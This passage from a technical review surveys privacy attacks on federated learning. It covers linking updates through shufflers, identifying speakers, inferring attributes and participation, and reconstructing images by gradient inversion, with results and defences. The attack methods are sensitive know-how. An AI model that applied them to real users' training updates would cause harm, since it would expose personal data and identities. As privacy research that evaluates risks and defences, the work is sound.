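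In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) linked updates across rounds to defeat a shuffler, a trusted intermediary that removes the senders' identities and reorders the updates before the server receives them. They trained a small language model for ten rounds and compared every update in each round with every update in the next. They then used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and joined the pairs across rounds into one chain of updates per supposed client.

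When 20 clients each held posts from a different newsgroup, every chain of updates was correct, but clients with one topic each are artificially easy to separate. With 70 real speakers from a collection of conversations, one client accounted for half the updates in a chain on average (a purity of 0.50), compared with 0.15 for random chains.

Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The server used a very small learning rate, so the shared model hardly changed between rounds, and every client took part in every round. Raising the learning rate 100-fold lowered purity on the newsgroups from 1.00 to 0.53. For 20 speakers, a tenfold increase lowered it from 0.50 to 0.30, not far above the 0.21 for random chains. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one pairing may work less well when the cohort changes, as it always does with phones.

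*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) used a setting closer to phone training, with 200 clients, of whom 20 took part in each of 50 rounds, or about five rounds per client on average. Most of the data were electricity readings, with one household per client. Each client chose how much random noise to add to its update before sending it. The server knew the amount because it needed it to give noisier updates less weight.

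When the attacker linked each noisy update to the most similar one, 18% of the links were correct. Riya and colleagues then trained a neural network on artificial pairs of clean and noisy gradients to remove noise of a known strength, which raised the share of correct links to 76%. The denoised gradients still had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the true ones, up from 0.12, so an attacker can often link updates without recovering them accurately. The candidate updates all came from the same 200 clients within a fixed window of rounds, and a larger population would offer more chances for a false link.

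An ordinary shuffler hides each update's sender, network address and place in the sending order, but delivers the update whole. In these tests it reduced linking but did not prevent it. Riya and colleagues propose shuffling each parameter separately among clients with similar noise levels. Suppose three phones send the updates (4, 1), (−1, 2) and (0, −3). The shuffler might deliver (−1, −3), (4, 2) and (0, 1). The first numbers still add up to 3 and the second to 0, so the new shared model is the same, but no delivered update matches one that a phone sent. With this defence, linking accuracy fell almost to chance.

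Shuffling by parameter still leaves every individual value visible. If only one person in the group has typed a rare word, the server can detect that somebody typed it, but not which other values came from the same phone. Users have to trust the shuffler because it receives complete updates. It also offers no protection to a client who is alone in a group. Riya and colleagues calculate that trying every way to reassemble an update with 10,000 parameters from four clients would take about $10^{6021}$ attempts, which rules out exhaustive search but not a more efficient method. They cite an earlier attack that reassembled last-layer parameters when the attacker knew the distribution of the target's data and the clients added no noise.

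Hiding the network route has the same limitation as ordinary shuffling: the contents of an update can still help identify its sender. In *UnlinkableDFL*, Feng, Grübl and colleagues (2026) built a system in which devices exchange encrypted fragments of models through relays, without a central server. They found that a curious recipient could still use fingerprints in the decrypted contents, but that this was harder when devices sent only part of an update or when data was more similar across clients. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes a system that also addresses the contents by dividing each model into chunks and sending them under several virtual identities.

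### Recognising speakers

Some data identify a person more directly than photographs of food or cars. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) identified clients almost perfectly from undefended updates based on motion-sensor data. Voice recordings are another example, since speaker recognition is an established technology.

Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, fine-tuned copies of a shared speech-recognition model, each on about four minutes of speech by one of several hundred TED speakers. Most speakers had two copies, trained on different speech. To determine whether two copies were trained on the same person's speech, the attack runs both on the same half hour of recordings of other people and measures how far the outputs of one hidden layer differ from those of the shared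 model. The mean and standard deviation of these differences serve as the speaker's fingerprint, so the attack doesn't compare the copies' parameters directly.

The researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the attack misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones. Among 634 speakers, it was 0.86% when the attack used the first hidden layer and 20.5% when it used the last. The 0.86% may partly reflect the model's design, because the model takes a standard numerical summary of the speaker's voice as an input. A more elaborate attack on the fifth layer still reached 1.94%. Most TED speakers give only one talk, so both copies probably also reflected the same microphone and hall.

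In *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) started with only the gradient from a single utterance of one to four seconds. Their attack first reconstructs the speech features, the numerical description of the sound that the model receives. The search begins with random features, tries 128 small random changes at a time and keeps those that bring the resulting gradient closer in direction to the observed one. Reconstruction takes three to six hours per utterance on one graphics processor. A speaker-recognition model then compares the reconstructed features with five public recordings of each of 2,484 possible speakers.

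With the reconstruction, the speaker-recognition model's first choice was correct for 34% of 600 utterances, and the right speaker was among its first five choices for 51%. With the original recordings, the same model's figures were 42% and 57%, so the reconstruction lost fairly little of what identified the speaker.

However, the attack depends on favourable conditions. The attacker must know the utterance's transcript and length, and the model had random weights because training had not yet begun. Dang and colleagues found that the reconstruction failed without any knowledge of the transcript. Averaging over more utterances also quickly weakened the attack. For utterances of one to two seconds, top-1 accuracy fell from 40% for a single utterance to 19% for a batch of four and 5% for a batch of eight. Averaging helps a classifier that looks for the user's offset, but this attack has to recover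 a particular recording before identifying its speaker. Taking several local steps on one utterance protected the speaker less, with accuracy still at 24.5% after eight steps. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, reduced accuracy to below 1% even at a rate of 10%.

### From small groups to real populations

The models in these experiments were mostly small by current standards. Users now often adapt a large language model by training only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) shows that an adapter can reveal the domain of its training data. This is much less specific than identifying a person, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether adapters identify individual users. Such a test would be worthwhile because an adapter trained on one person's messages is a product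 of that person's data alone.

The small number of people is a more serious limitation. Most of the experiments had a few hundred candidates or fewer, usually in a closed setting, and even Dang and colleagues had only about 2,500, whereas a deployed model may train on 100,000 to 10 million phones. Suppose a server holds updates from $N$ devices, one of which belongs to the target. If a matcher recognises the target with probability $s$ and wrongly accepts any other device with probability $f$, the chance that an accepted update really is the target's is

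$$P = \frac{s}{s + f(N-1)}.$$

With 10,000 devices and a false-positive rate of 1%, the matcher wrongly accepts about 100 updates. Even if it never misses the target, an accepted update has only about a 1% chance of being the target's. The 0.86% error rate that Tomashenko and colleagues measured would still produce about 86 false matches. For an accepted update to be more likely right than wrong, the false-positive rate has to be below about 1 in 10,000.

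Top-1 accuracy can be high in a small group even when many users would outscore the true one in a larger group. On OpenImages, the classifier identified the right person among 327 people 51.9% of the time. If every other user were equally likely to outscore the true one, each would have about a 0.2% chance of doing so. Among 10,000 users, about 20 would then outscore the true one.

That calculation does not account for some people being easier to recognise than others. Orekondy and colleagues examined eight PIPA users closely. Five had an average precision of 99 or 100, and one had 16. A matcher that accepts very few updates could therefore fail to identify most people and still reliably identify the most distinctive ones. The average false-positive rate is a poor measure of the risk to somebody with unusual habits.

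Repeated observations also help the attacker. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, analyse a related problem in which several institutions each release noisy information about the same person. They prove that the number of releases an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the population. Singling out one person takes about 5.7 bits of information among 53 people, 13.3 bits among 10,000 and 23.3 bits among 10 million, so the largest population requires only about four times as much information as the smallest. The proof assumes that the releases are independent once the person's identity is fixed. Updates from one phone often aren't, because they may come from the same data. The server also has to link the updates before it can combine them. A second independent test with a 1% false-match rate would reduce 100 false matches to about one,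 but a stranger who resembles the target in one round will often do so in the next.

In practice, knowing when the target took part may help an attacker most. Suppose each round trains on 500 phones out of a million, and the attacker's test for one target wrongly matches 1% of other users' updates. Testing every update then produces about five false matches per round. The target takes part only once in 2,000 rounds on average, so there are about 10,000 false matches for each true one. If connection logs show that the target's phone was in a particular round, the attacker has only that round's five or so false matches to rule out. A shuffler that removes network addresses and timing is therefore valuable, even though the updates themselves remain recognisable.

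Other details that arrive with an update can narrow the candidates. A keyboard model for a less common language has fewer users. FedAvg clients report how many examples they hold, and an unusual number may stay nearly the same between rounds. In the system Riya and colleagues studied, the chosen noise level divides the clients into five groups.

The update's contents can also reduce the number of candidates. If the last layer reveals a subject that only one in a thousand users photographs, about 10 of 10,000 devices remain. A matcher with a 1% false positive rate would then have only about a 10% chance of wrongly accepting any of them, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to that subject. An attacker who already knows that an update came from one of ten particular people has the same task as the classifier in the experiments, which is to choose from a fixed list of people, but the list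 is shorter.

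## Inferring personal attributes and participation

An observer who cannot identify the sender of an update may still be able to infer the sender's gender. This takes less preparation than re-identification because the auxiliary data can come from people other than the sender, and any suitable dataset labelled by gender may be enough.

### Four questions about a user

A health app might train a shared model on users' daily entries about sleep, exercise and medication. An attacker who knows everything in a user's Tuesday entry except the medication might try to infer it. An attacker who has seen none of the entries might try to infer the user's gender, which is the same in all of them, or estimate the share of days the user took medication. Another attacker might only want to know whether the user's entries were used to train the model.

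Attribute inference means guessing a missing field or a shared trait, though some researchers call it property inference when the trait is not among the model's inputs. Distribution inference means estimating the share of the data that has a trait, and subject membership inference means finding out whether a person's data was used in training.

An attack shows that an update leaks information only if the attacker guesses more accurately with the update than without it. The accuracy possible without the update depends on what the attacker is trying to infer. If the user slept badly and skipped exercise on Tuesday, medication is more likely, so an attacker could often fill in the medication field from the rest of the entry. An attacker who knows nothing about the user can still guess the more common gender. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Exploiting Unintended Feature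 Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that any useful model reveals something about the population, so a privacy attack has to reveal more about the training examples than about other members of the same class.

### Learning to recognise a trait

Melis and colleagues also devised the attack that several later studies follow. It works like the re-identification attack but infers traits instead of names. The attacker computes gradients at the current model on small batches of auxiliary examples, some with the trait and some without, and uses them to train a classifier. The classifier then estimates the probability that an observed update came from data with the trait. Melis and colleagues mostly used a simple classifier, a random forest in which 50 decision trees vote, and training their attack models took less than a minute on average without a graphics processor.

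An attacker who sees several updates from the same user can combine the evidence by Bayes' rule, as Li and colleagues do. For a trait value $a$ and gradients $g_1, \dots, g_R$ from $R$ rounds,

$$\log P(a \mid g_1,\dots,g_R) \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log P(a \mid g_r) - (R-1)\log P(a) + C,$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of the population with that value and $C$ is the same for every value. Each term in the sum already takes the population share into account, so the formula subtracts the surplus copies. Suppose 20% of users have a trait and the first update raises the probability to 50%. The odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. A second update that is just as informative multiplies them by four again, to 4:1, and the probability becomes 80%.

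The rule treats the rounds as independent given the trait. When a phone trains on the same photographs each round, this makes the attacker overconfident, although the guess may still improve.

### Traits unrelated to the task

In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, the attacker is another participant, who sees only how the shared model changes. When there are two participants, the attacker can subtract its own contribution to get the other participant's gradient on a single batch. The researchers trained models on 13,233 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, in batches of 32. Half of the target's batches contained only people with the trait in question, and the rest contained only people without it.

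The AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random batch with the trait than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Using the gradients of a gender classifier, the attack reached an AUC of 1.0 at detecting whether a batch showed Black people, even though this label had a correlation of only −0.005 with gender. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the AUC was at least 0.91 and the correlation was at most 0.16 in magnitude. Knowing one of two almost uncorrelated labels reveals practically nothing about the other, so the attack must have used information in the gradient besides the task labels.

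Melis and colleagues found a likely source of this leakage in the model's early layers. When they plotted how the gender classifier represented the photographs, its first layers grouped them by race and only a later layer grouped them by gender. The network had learned features that its task did not require, and because a layer's gradients depend on the features it computes, those gradients can carry information about race.

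The attack was harder on mixed batches but still worked. For three of the five people tested, the AUC stayed above 0.8 when only half of the photographs in a batch showed that person. In a model that rated restaurant and other reviews, the attack recognised each of ten prolific reviewers with an AUC above 0.95 when that reviewer had written only 30% of the batch. The researchers could also follow a trait over time. The attack's score for a particular face rose when photographs of that person entered the training data and fell when they left, so an attacker might learn, for instance, that somebody new had appeared in a user's life.

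The attack weakened as more people took part. The AUC on faces was around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined further up to the maximum of 30. Some reviewers remained easy to recognise, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. When participants trained on all their data before reporting, as in FedAvg, the attack detected two of four faces in groups of three and five. The decline with more participants applies only to an attacker who sees just the merged update, not to a server that receives each phone's update separately.

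### An inference game on five datasets

Li and colleagues study the questions about fields, traits and shares under common rules, describing each test as a game. The data owner draws a hidden value, such as "female", and then a batch of examples with that value. In each round, the owner computes the gradient on this batch, and the model trains for one pass over the whole training set. The attacker receives the gradients and models from the observed rounds and wins if it names the hidden value. Li and colleagues also tested five defences.

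By default, the attacker had 1,000 labelled auxiliary examples and a random forest of 50 trees. Batches contained 16 examples in the tests on traits and 128 in the test on shares. In the test on shares, the attacker chose among six ranges, from none of the batch to more than 80%. The table gives the AUROC for attackers who combined several rounds.

| Dataset | Model predicts | Attacker infers | Correlation of the two | Shared trait | Share with the trait |
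|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | income | gender | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Health (medical records) | mortality risk | gender | −0.11 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| CREMA-D (acted speech) | emotion | gender | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | smiling | high cheekbones | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| UTKFace (faces) | age group | ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Li and colleagues removed gender from the model's inputs for the table's results on the census and medical records. Leaving it in changed the scores little, to 0.999 and 0.81. Other fields can reveal gender, such as the census field for family relationship, which has values like "husband" and "wife". Deleting a sensitive column before training may therefore give an app's users little protection.

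High average scores can also hide large differences in reliability. When gender was among the inputs and the false positive rate was capped at 1%, the attack detected 98% of true cases in the census records but only 16% in the medical records, where almost a fifth of patients have their gender recorded as "unknown". The researchers also tested re-identification among five candidates under the same rules, and the AUROC was 0.89 for celebrities' faces and 0.68 for actors' voices.

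With only 100 labelled auxiliary census records, the attack on gender reached an AUROC of 0.92. Single gradients became less informative as training went on, but combining gradients from several rounds improved the attack on most datasets. With 100 auxiliary records, however, an attacker who saw ten rounds did no better than one who saw five. Li and colleagues think this is because small errors in each round's classifier accumulate when the attacker adds up the results.

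Because averaging preserves what examples share, all the attacks improved with larger batches. For phones, this result needs a qualification. In the tests of traits, the 16 examples in a batch of women's data generally came from different women, so their other habits averaged out along with the noise. On a phone, all 16 come from the same woman. In the notation used earlier, her offset $u_k$ consists of a part common to women and a part of her own:

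$$\bar g_k = \mu + t_{\text{female}} + r_k + \bar\varepsilon_k .$$

More examples from the same phone shrink $\bar\varepsilon_k$ but not $r_k$. For an attacker trying to infer gender, $r_k$ is noise, so accuracy should level off sooner than it did in these tests. The game also uses a single gradient per round, as in FedSGD, rather than the result of several local steps.

### What the attacker could guess without the update

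Li and colleagues compare their attacker with one who sees no gradients and always names the most common value. They define the advantage as

$$\text{Adv} = \frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*},$$

where $p$ is the attack's success rate and $p^*$ that of the constant guess, and they count negative values as zero. The advantage is the share of the constant guess's mistakes that the attack avoids. For gender on the census records it was 0.94. Always guessing the more common gender would be wrong about 32% of the time, and the attack was wrong about 2% of the time.

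This is a fair baseline for an anonymous update from an unknown person. If the attacker knows who sent it, the baseline should include everything else the attacker knows. A first name alone usually reveals gender, so the update adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for partly known records, where an attacker may be able to infer the missing field from the others. They avoid it by giving their attacker no part of the record.

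The task's own labels can also reveal a trait. In CelebA, smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.69. If half of people had each trait, about 85% of those with high cheekbones would be smiling, compared with 15% of the others. A batch of 16 would then contain about 13 or 14 smiles if everyone in it had high cheekbones, and two or three if no one did. An attacker who recovered only the label counts from the last layer could tell these batches apart almost every time, so the near-perfect score in the table does not require any leak beyond the labels. The result for emotional speech is better evidence of such a leak, because the attack still reached 0.90 with a correlation of only −0.01.

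*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) repeated the single-batch attack of Melis and colleagues and compared the attacker's gain with how much the learned features contributed to the model's own task. For at least one sensitive attribute, the attacker's gain was larger. It was larger still when the attacker saw the features directly, which is consistent with the view that gradients are a noisy version of the features.

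Orekondy and colleagues inferred five traits from updates to their PIPA model, whose only task was to recognise objects. They used a separate classifier for each trait, and accuracy was 98.5% for glasses, 93.1% for gender, 91.3% for hair length, 89.1% for age group and 85.2% for hair colour. A classifier for identity was 87.6% accurate. They then trained one network to infer a trait and the person's identity together. Accuracy rose to 88.7% for hair colour and stayed the same for hair length. For identity, it rose to between 90% and 92%, depending on the trait.

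These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how common each value was. If 95% of the updates came from people without glasses, always guessing "no glasses" would be 95% accurate. Also, to learn identities, the network must have been trained on other updates from the same people, so it could identify a person and output the hair colour linked to them in training, without detecting hair colour in the update. An attacker who holds data on the target could do the same. This wouldn't work for a target the attacker has no data on, so accuracy might be lower.

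### Missing fields and the size of the local dataset

Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, studied an attacker who knows every field of a client's records except one. The models predict a number, such as income, which the attacker also knows. Earlier attacks search for the missing values whose combined gradient most closely matches the direction of the client's updates. In a test with four clients and census records, this approach inferred gender correctly for 60% of records when each client held 64 records, but did no better than random guessing when each held 256.

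This seems to contradict the finding that larger batches increase the risk, but the two attacks look for different things. Let $\delta$ be the change that a trait makes to one example's gradient in some direction, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of everything else that varies between examples. If all $n$ examples share the trait, their average shifts by $\delta$ and its noise is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the trait belongs to one example only, the average shifts by just $\delta/n$ against the same noise. The ratios of signal to noise are

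$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \quad\text{for a shared trait}, \qquad \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{for one example's field}.$$

With $\delta = \sigma$, both ratios are 1 for a single example, but with 256 examples the first is 16 and the second is about 0.06. An attacker who knows the other fields faces less noise but has to work out 256 unknown values from the same update.

Diana and colleagues found a stronger attack that starts from a model fitted to the client's own data. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing field and keeps the one for which the model's prediction comes closest to the known number. For a linear model and a field that is either 0 or 1, they prove that

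$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2},$$

where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and $\theta_s$ is the weight of the missing field. Changing the field moves the prediction by $\theta_s$, so the attacker chooses wrongly only if the model's error on that record is at least half of $\theta_s$. Each wrong choice thus accounts for a squared error of at least $\theta_s^2/4$, and an average of $E$ leaves room for only so many. If the field changes predicted income by $10,000 and the typical (root-mean-square) error is $2,000, the attack gets at least 84% of the records right.

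The attack is stronger when the model fits the client's records better, so the attacker wants the model the client would reach by training alone. For linear regression with full-batch steps, an attacker can calculate that model exactly after watching $d + 1$ exchanges with the client, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For neural networks, an honest-but-curious server can use the last model the client returned. A malicious server can keep sending the client its own model, slightly adjusted, until the model fits the client's data closely.

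In a test with ten clients holding census records from Louisiana, an attack using the last returned model inferred gender correctly for 75% of records, compared with 60% for gradient matching. When the server manipulated the model for 50 more rounds, the figure rose to 94%. In a larger test with 51 clients, the model-based attack reached only 56% without manipulation and 78% with it. Clients with fewer records were more vulnerable to every version of the attack, since a model fits a small dataset more closely. However, these clients took part in every round, and a server could not send 50 altered models to a phone that joins only once or twice.

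Some of this accuracy comes from patterns that hold across the population. The Louisiana records were split among clients in a way that strengthened the link between gender and income, and all the attacks became more accurate as that link grew stronger. On a third dataset, the attacker inferred who smoked with 96% accuracy, but already knew each person's medical charges, which tend to be higher for smokers. When Diana and colleagues tried the model-based attack on classification, it inferred gender solely from whether the person's income was high or low, which anyone with general census statistics could have done without the client's model.

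### Whether a person's data was used

A server usually knows which devices connected, so participation is mainly a secret from other clients and from people who receive the finished model. Keeping it secret matters most when participation itself reveals something sensitive, as with a model trained only on patients with a certain disease.

Most researchers who study participation check whether one exact record was in the training data. Melis and colleagues did this for models of text and locations, whose embedding layers reveal which words or places a batch contains. If a batch contained every place in a known location history, they concluded that the history was in the training data. The test never missed a history that was there, but larger batches contain more places and so produce more false matches. The share of positive results that were correct fell from 99% with 100 histories per batch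 to 62% with 2,000.

An attacker targeting a person rarely has the exact photographs on that person's phone. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani et al., 2022) therefore assumes that the attacker has other examples from the same person. The attacker must decide whether the training data came from a group of people $S_0$ or from $S_0$ plus the target. The simpler of the paper's two attacks counts how many of the target's examples the model predicts with an error below some threshold. The other counts the training rounds in which the error on those examples fell. The attacker sets the thresholds using data from people whose participation is already known.

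The researchers tested this on handwriting from 3,500 people. They distributed characters written by half of them among 16 organisations for training, and held back part of each person's writing for the attacker. The simpler attack correctly determined whether someone had participated 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It needed only the trained model's predictions and remained effective when the attacker knew the participation status of as few as five people. Having the exact training images helped only a little. The attacker cannot infer participation from auxiliary data alone, because the writers were divided at random, and such data can mislead. A model may have low errors on someone's very regular handwriting even if it was not trained on it.

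Suri and colleagues tried the same attacks on lines spoken by Shakespeare's characters and did no better than chance. The model predicted the next letter, and the characters use letters in much the same way, so it predicted about equally well for characters in its training data and characters outside it.

The handwriting result concerns organisations that each held many people's data. On phones, each client holds one person's data, so inferring subject membership means inferring whether a particular client took part. The same attack can be used unchanged, since it does not depend on how the data are divided. It may be less accurate, however, because each of the 1,750 writers contributed about 70 characters to a model that trained on them for 100 rounds, while a phone may contribute only once to a model shared with millions of others.

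## Reconstructing images by matching gradients

Gradient inversion aims to reconstruct the training examples themselves, rather than infer a single fact about a user, such as an attribute or whether they participated in training. Dang and colleagues did this with short recordings of speech. Most research concerns images and assumes that the server receives each client's update separately.

### Searching for a match

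In the text-message example, the server could calculate the average length of phone A's messages directly from the one-step update of +4, or find it by trial and error. A guess of 8 words gives an update of +2, which is too small, and raising the guess to 12 gives +4. Gradient inversion applies this trial-and-error method to images. The server has the client's starting model, so it can compute the gradient that any set of images would produce, and it adjusts the images until their gradient matches the one it received. A match may not be enough to recover the client's data, since in the text-message example any ten messages that average 12 words give the same update.

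An attack on a single FedSGD update usually begins by recovering the labels from the last layer. The attacker then fills the unknown images with random noise and computes the gradient they would give. Next, the attacker calculates how the mismatch with the observed gradient would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and shifts all the pixels in the direction that reduces the mismatch. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review with its own experiments, repeated this step 24,000 times per attack.

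The most widely used objective is

$$\min_x \;\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x) + 1 - \cos\bigl(g(x), g^*\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the guess, $g(x)$ is the gradient it gives and $g^*$ is the gradient the client sent. One minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients, called the cosine distance, is zero when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences are large in noise and mostly small in photographs, so the term steers the search towards smooth images, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts.

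An attacker who knows the labels only has to find the pixels, which is much easier than searching for images and labels together. If the client also returns its running averages from batch normalisation, the attacker can use them to penalise guesses that produce a different mean and variance inside the network. Earlier attacks used these averages unchanged, although by default they are 90% the server's previous values and 10% the client's. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues undo this mixing in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. If the server sent a mean of $\mu_{t-1}$ and received $\mu_t$, the mean of the client's own batch was $10\mu_t - 9\mu_{t-1}$. For example, if the server sent 2.0 and received 2.3, the client's mean was 5.0. The formula is exact only if the client takes a single local step.

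### From noise to learned priors

Researchers usually credit the attack to Zhu, Liu and Han, who in 2019 searched for the image and its label together and measured the mismatch between gradients by Euclidean distance. Their public code attacked a small, shallow network. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues introduced the cosine distance and the smoothness term and reconstructed larger images from deeper networks. Yin and colleagues later improved the reconstruction of whole batches. According to *DRAUN* (2025), a paper on attacking systems that delete a client's data from a trained model, Yin and colleagues also showed that an attacker can read the labels from the last layer instead of searching for them.

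An image can be smooth and still look nothing like a photograph, so later attacks use a stronger prior (an assumption about which images are plausible). Many of these attacks get their prior from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, so every guess resembles the generator's training images. GIAS, an attack that Jeon and colleagues published in 2021, first adjusts the latent code and then the generator's parameters, which lets it produce images the original generator could not.

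More recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) use one to clean up the output of existing attacks. They run an attack on public images resembling the client's, then train the diffusion model to recover the originals from the noisy reconstructions. Adding this model to two attacks made reconstructions up to 46% more similar to the originals on DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgement. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses a related kind of generative model.

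An attacker without suitable public images can take extra constraints from the gradient itself, as Bouros and Liavas (2026) do in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. If the model's first layer is fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input, its gradient is built from weighted sums of the input images. Each unknown image must then be a combination of a few patterns that the attacker can compute. For 16 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, this reduces the number of unknowns in the search from 49,152 to 256. The constraints improved reconstruction substantially in some of the settings they tested.

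### Imitating one user's pictures

Before Zhu, Liu and Han's paper, *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) used a GAN to attack one chosen client, the target. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that evaluates the generated images. In this attack, the discriminator predicts whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the target or another client. In each round, the server builds the discriminator from the shared model plus the target's update, so the discriminator contains what the model has just learned from the target's data.

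To learn the third judgement, the discriminator needs examples from every client, which the server doesn't have. The server creates substitutes by gradient matching: it searches for images that would produce each client's update, with an added term that favours smooth images. The server also needs some real images of the same general kind, and the researchers suggest using the test set that a server normally keeps.

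In one experiment, ten clients each held 100 handwritten digits, and the target's digits were rotated. The generator learned to produce rotated digits. In another, the target held photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other clients held pictures that included the same two people without glasses. The generated faces of those two people wore glasses, and the generated faces of people who were not in the target's photographs were badly distorted.

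These results show that the generator learned something specific to the target, though the researchers had made the target unusually distinctive. They do not show that it reproduced particular photographs. Wang and colleagues compared the images using the inception score, which is higher when images are clear and varied according to a classifier. A version of the attack in which the server trains a separate model with the target alone scored 1.61, higher than the real photographs' 1.55, so the score cannot measure how closely the images resemble private ones. In this attack, the server also follows the same clients over many rounds, which it could do with institutions but seldom with phones.

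### What the prior invents

A convincing picture can come mostly from the generator. Guo and colleagues showed this with an attack that adjusts only the latent code of a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise but kept the correct labels, the attack still produced plausible images of the right kind of object, because the label determined the subject and the generator filled in the rest. On CIFAR-100, whose small pictures differ from those in ImageNet, the same generator's images did not even show the same subjects as the originals.

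The same problem is more serious with faces, because viewers can easily believe that a realistic portrait shows the user. In *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) grouped CelebA photographs by person and computed one gradient for each of 50 people, using 30 photographs per person. Their attack looks for a single representative face rather than reconstructing all 30 photographs. It makes 30 slightly altered copies of its guess at that face, compares their combined gradient with the observed one, and uses a diffusion model trained on other faces to keep the result realistic.

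Face-detection software found a face in every reconstruction from the diffusion attack but in only 17% of those from GIAS, even though the GIAS generator had seen the private photographs in training. However, the faces from the diffusion attack were often wrong. Face-classification software assigned the correct gender to 71% of them and the correct race to 29%, compared with 94% and 89% for the original photographs. Except for gender, the new attack revealed most traits no better than the older ones, whose distorted images apparently still contained useful clues. Li and colleagues also found that failed reconstructions tended to go wrong near the end, when the diffusion model was adding fine detail. Preventing it from adding that detail might make inferred traits more accurate, but the picture would look worse.

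Valadi and colleagues measured how much a very good prior could help. They started the search from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise, which gives the attacker more information than any realistic prior would. For two Swin networks adapted to small images, the attack ended close to the original from any starting point, including pure noise. For three other networks, the result was only about as good as the starting image, apart from noise that the smoothness term could remove, so the gradient had added little.

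### Several pictures from one person

A user's photographs often show the same subjects, which makes them harder for an attacker to separate. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures and varied how many shared a label. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how close two images are pixel by pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. A plain grey rectangle scores about 12 dB against a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25.

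| Pictures with the same label | PSNR of the reconstructions | Cosine similarity of one picture's gradient to the whole batch's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 dB | −0.03 |
| 2 | 20.0 dB | 0.74 |
| 3 | 18.4 dB | 0.90 |
| 4 | 14.0 dB | 0.95 |

When all four pictures share a label, the gradient of any one of them almost matches the gradient of the batch, so the attacker can get a good match without finding four different pictures. Larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and more training also made reconstruction worse in these experiments. Reconstructing a single picture with a 50-layer network was harder than reconstructing a batch of 64 with an 18-layer network.

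Grouping by user therefore protects individual photographs to some extent, but because the photographs share a label, the gradient also preserves what they have in common. An attack that looks for one representative image can use this, although its result tends towards an average of the batch. If the user photographed many different scenes, the average may show nothing recognisable. If the batch is a burst of ten nearly identical shots, the average would be close to each of them, and the attacker would lose little by failing to separate them. Near-duplicates could thus weaken the protection that a large batch gives. This still needs a direct test, because the experiments described here grouped photographs by the person shown in them or used artificial batches, rather than using the camera rolls of the people who took them.

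### Several local steps

In FedAvg, the client's update is a sum of gradients computed at different models. If the client takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on the same data, *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_{w_\tau}(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the client's data and $g_{w_\tau}$ is the gradient at the model $w_\tau$. The server has $w_0$ and $w_T$ but none of the models in between. An attacker who treats the whole update as one gradient at $w_0$ makes an error that grows with $T$. In the text-message example, phone A's two-step update was +6. Read as a single step, it would imply an average of 4 + 6/0.5 = 16 words, when the true average is 12.

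The attacker can instead simulate the local training for each guess and compare the result with the client's update. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with one to five local epochs. The reconstructions scored 11.5 to 15.2 dB when the attacker knew the client's training settings, 10.9 to 13.7 dB when the attacker used the wrong settings, and 10.5 to 11.6 dB without any simulation. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary FedAvg resists this kind of attack. On phones, the server's operator normally chooses the training settings, so the results with known settings are the relevant ones, but even these reconstructions are poor compared with those from single-step attacks.

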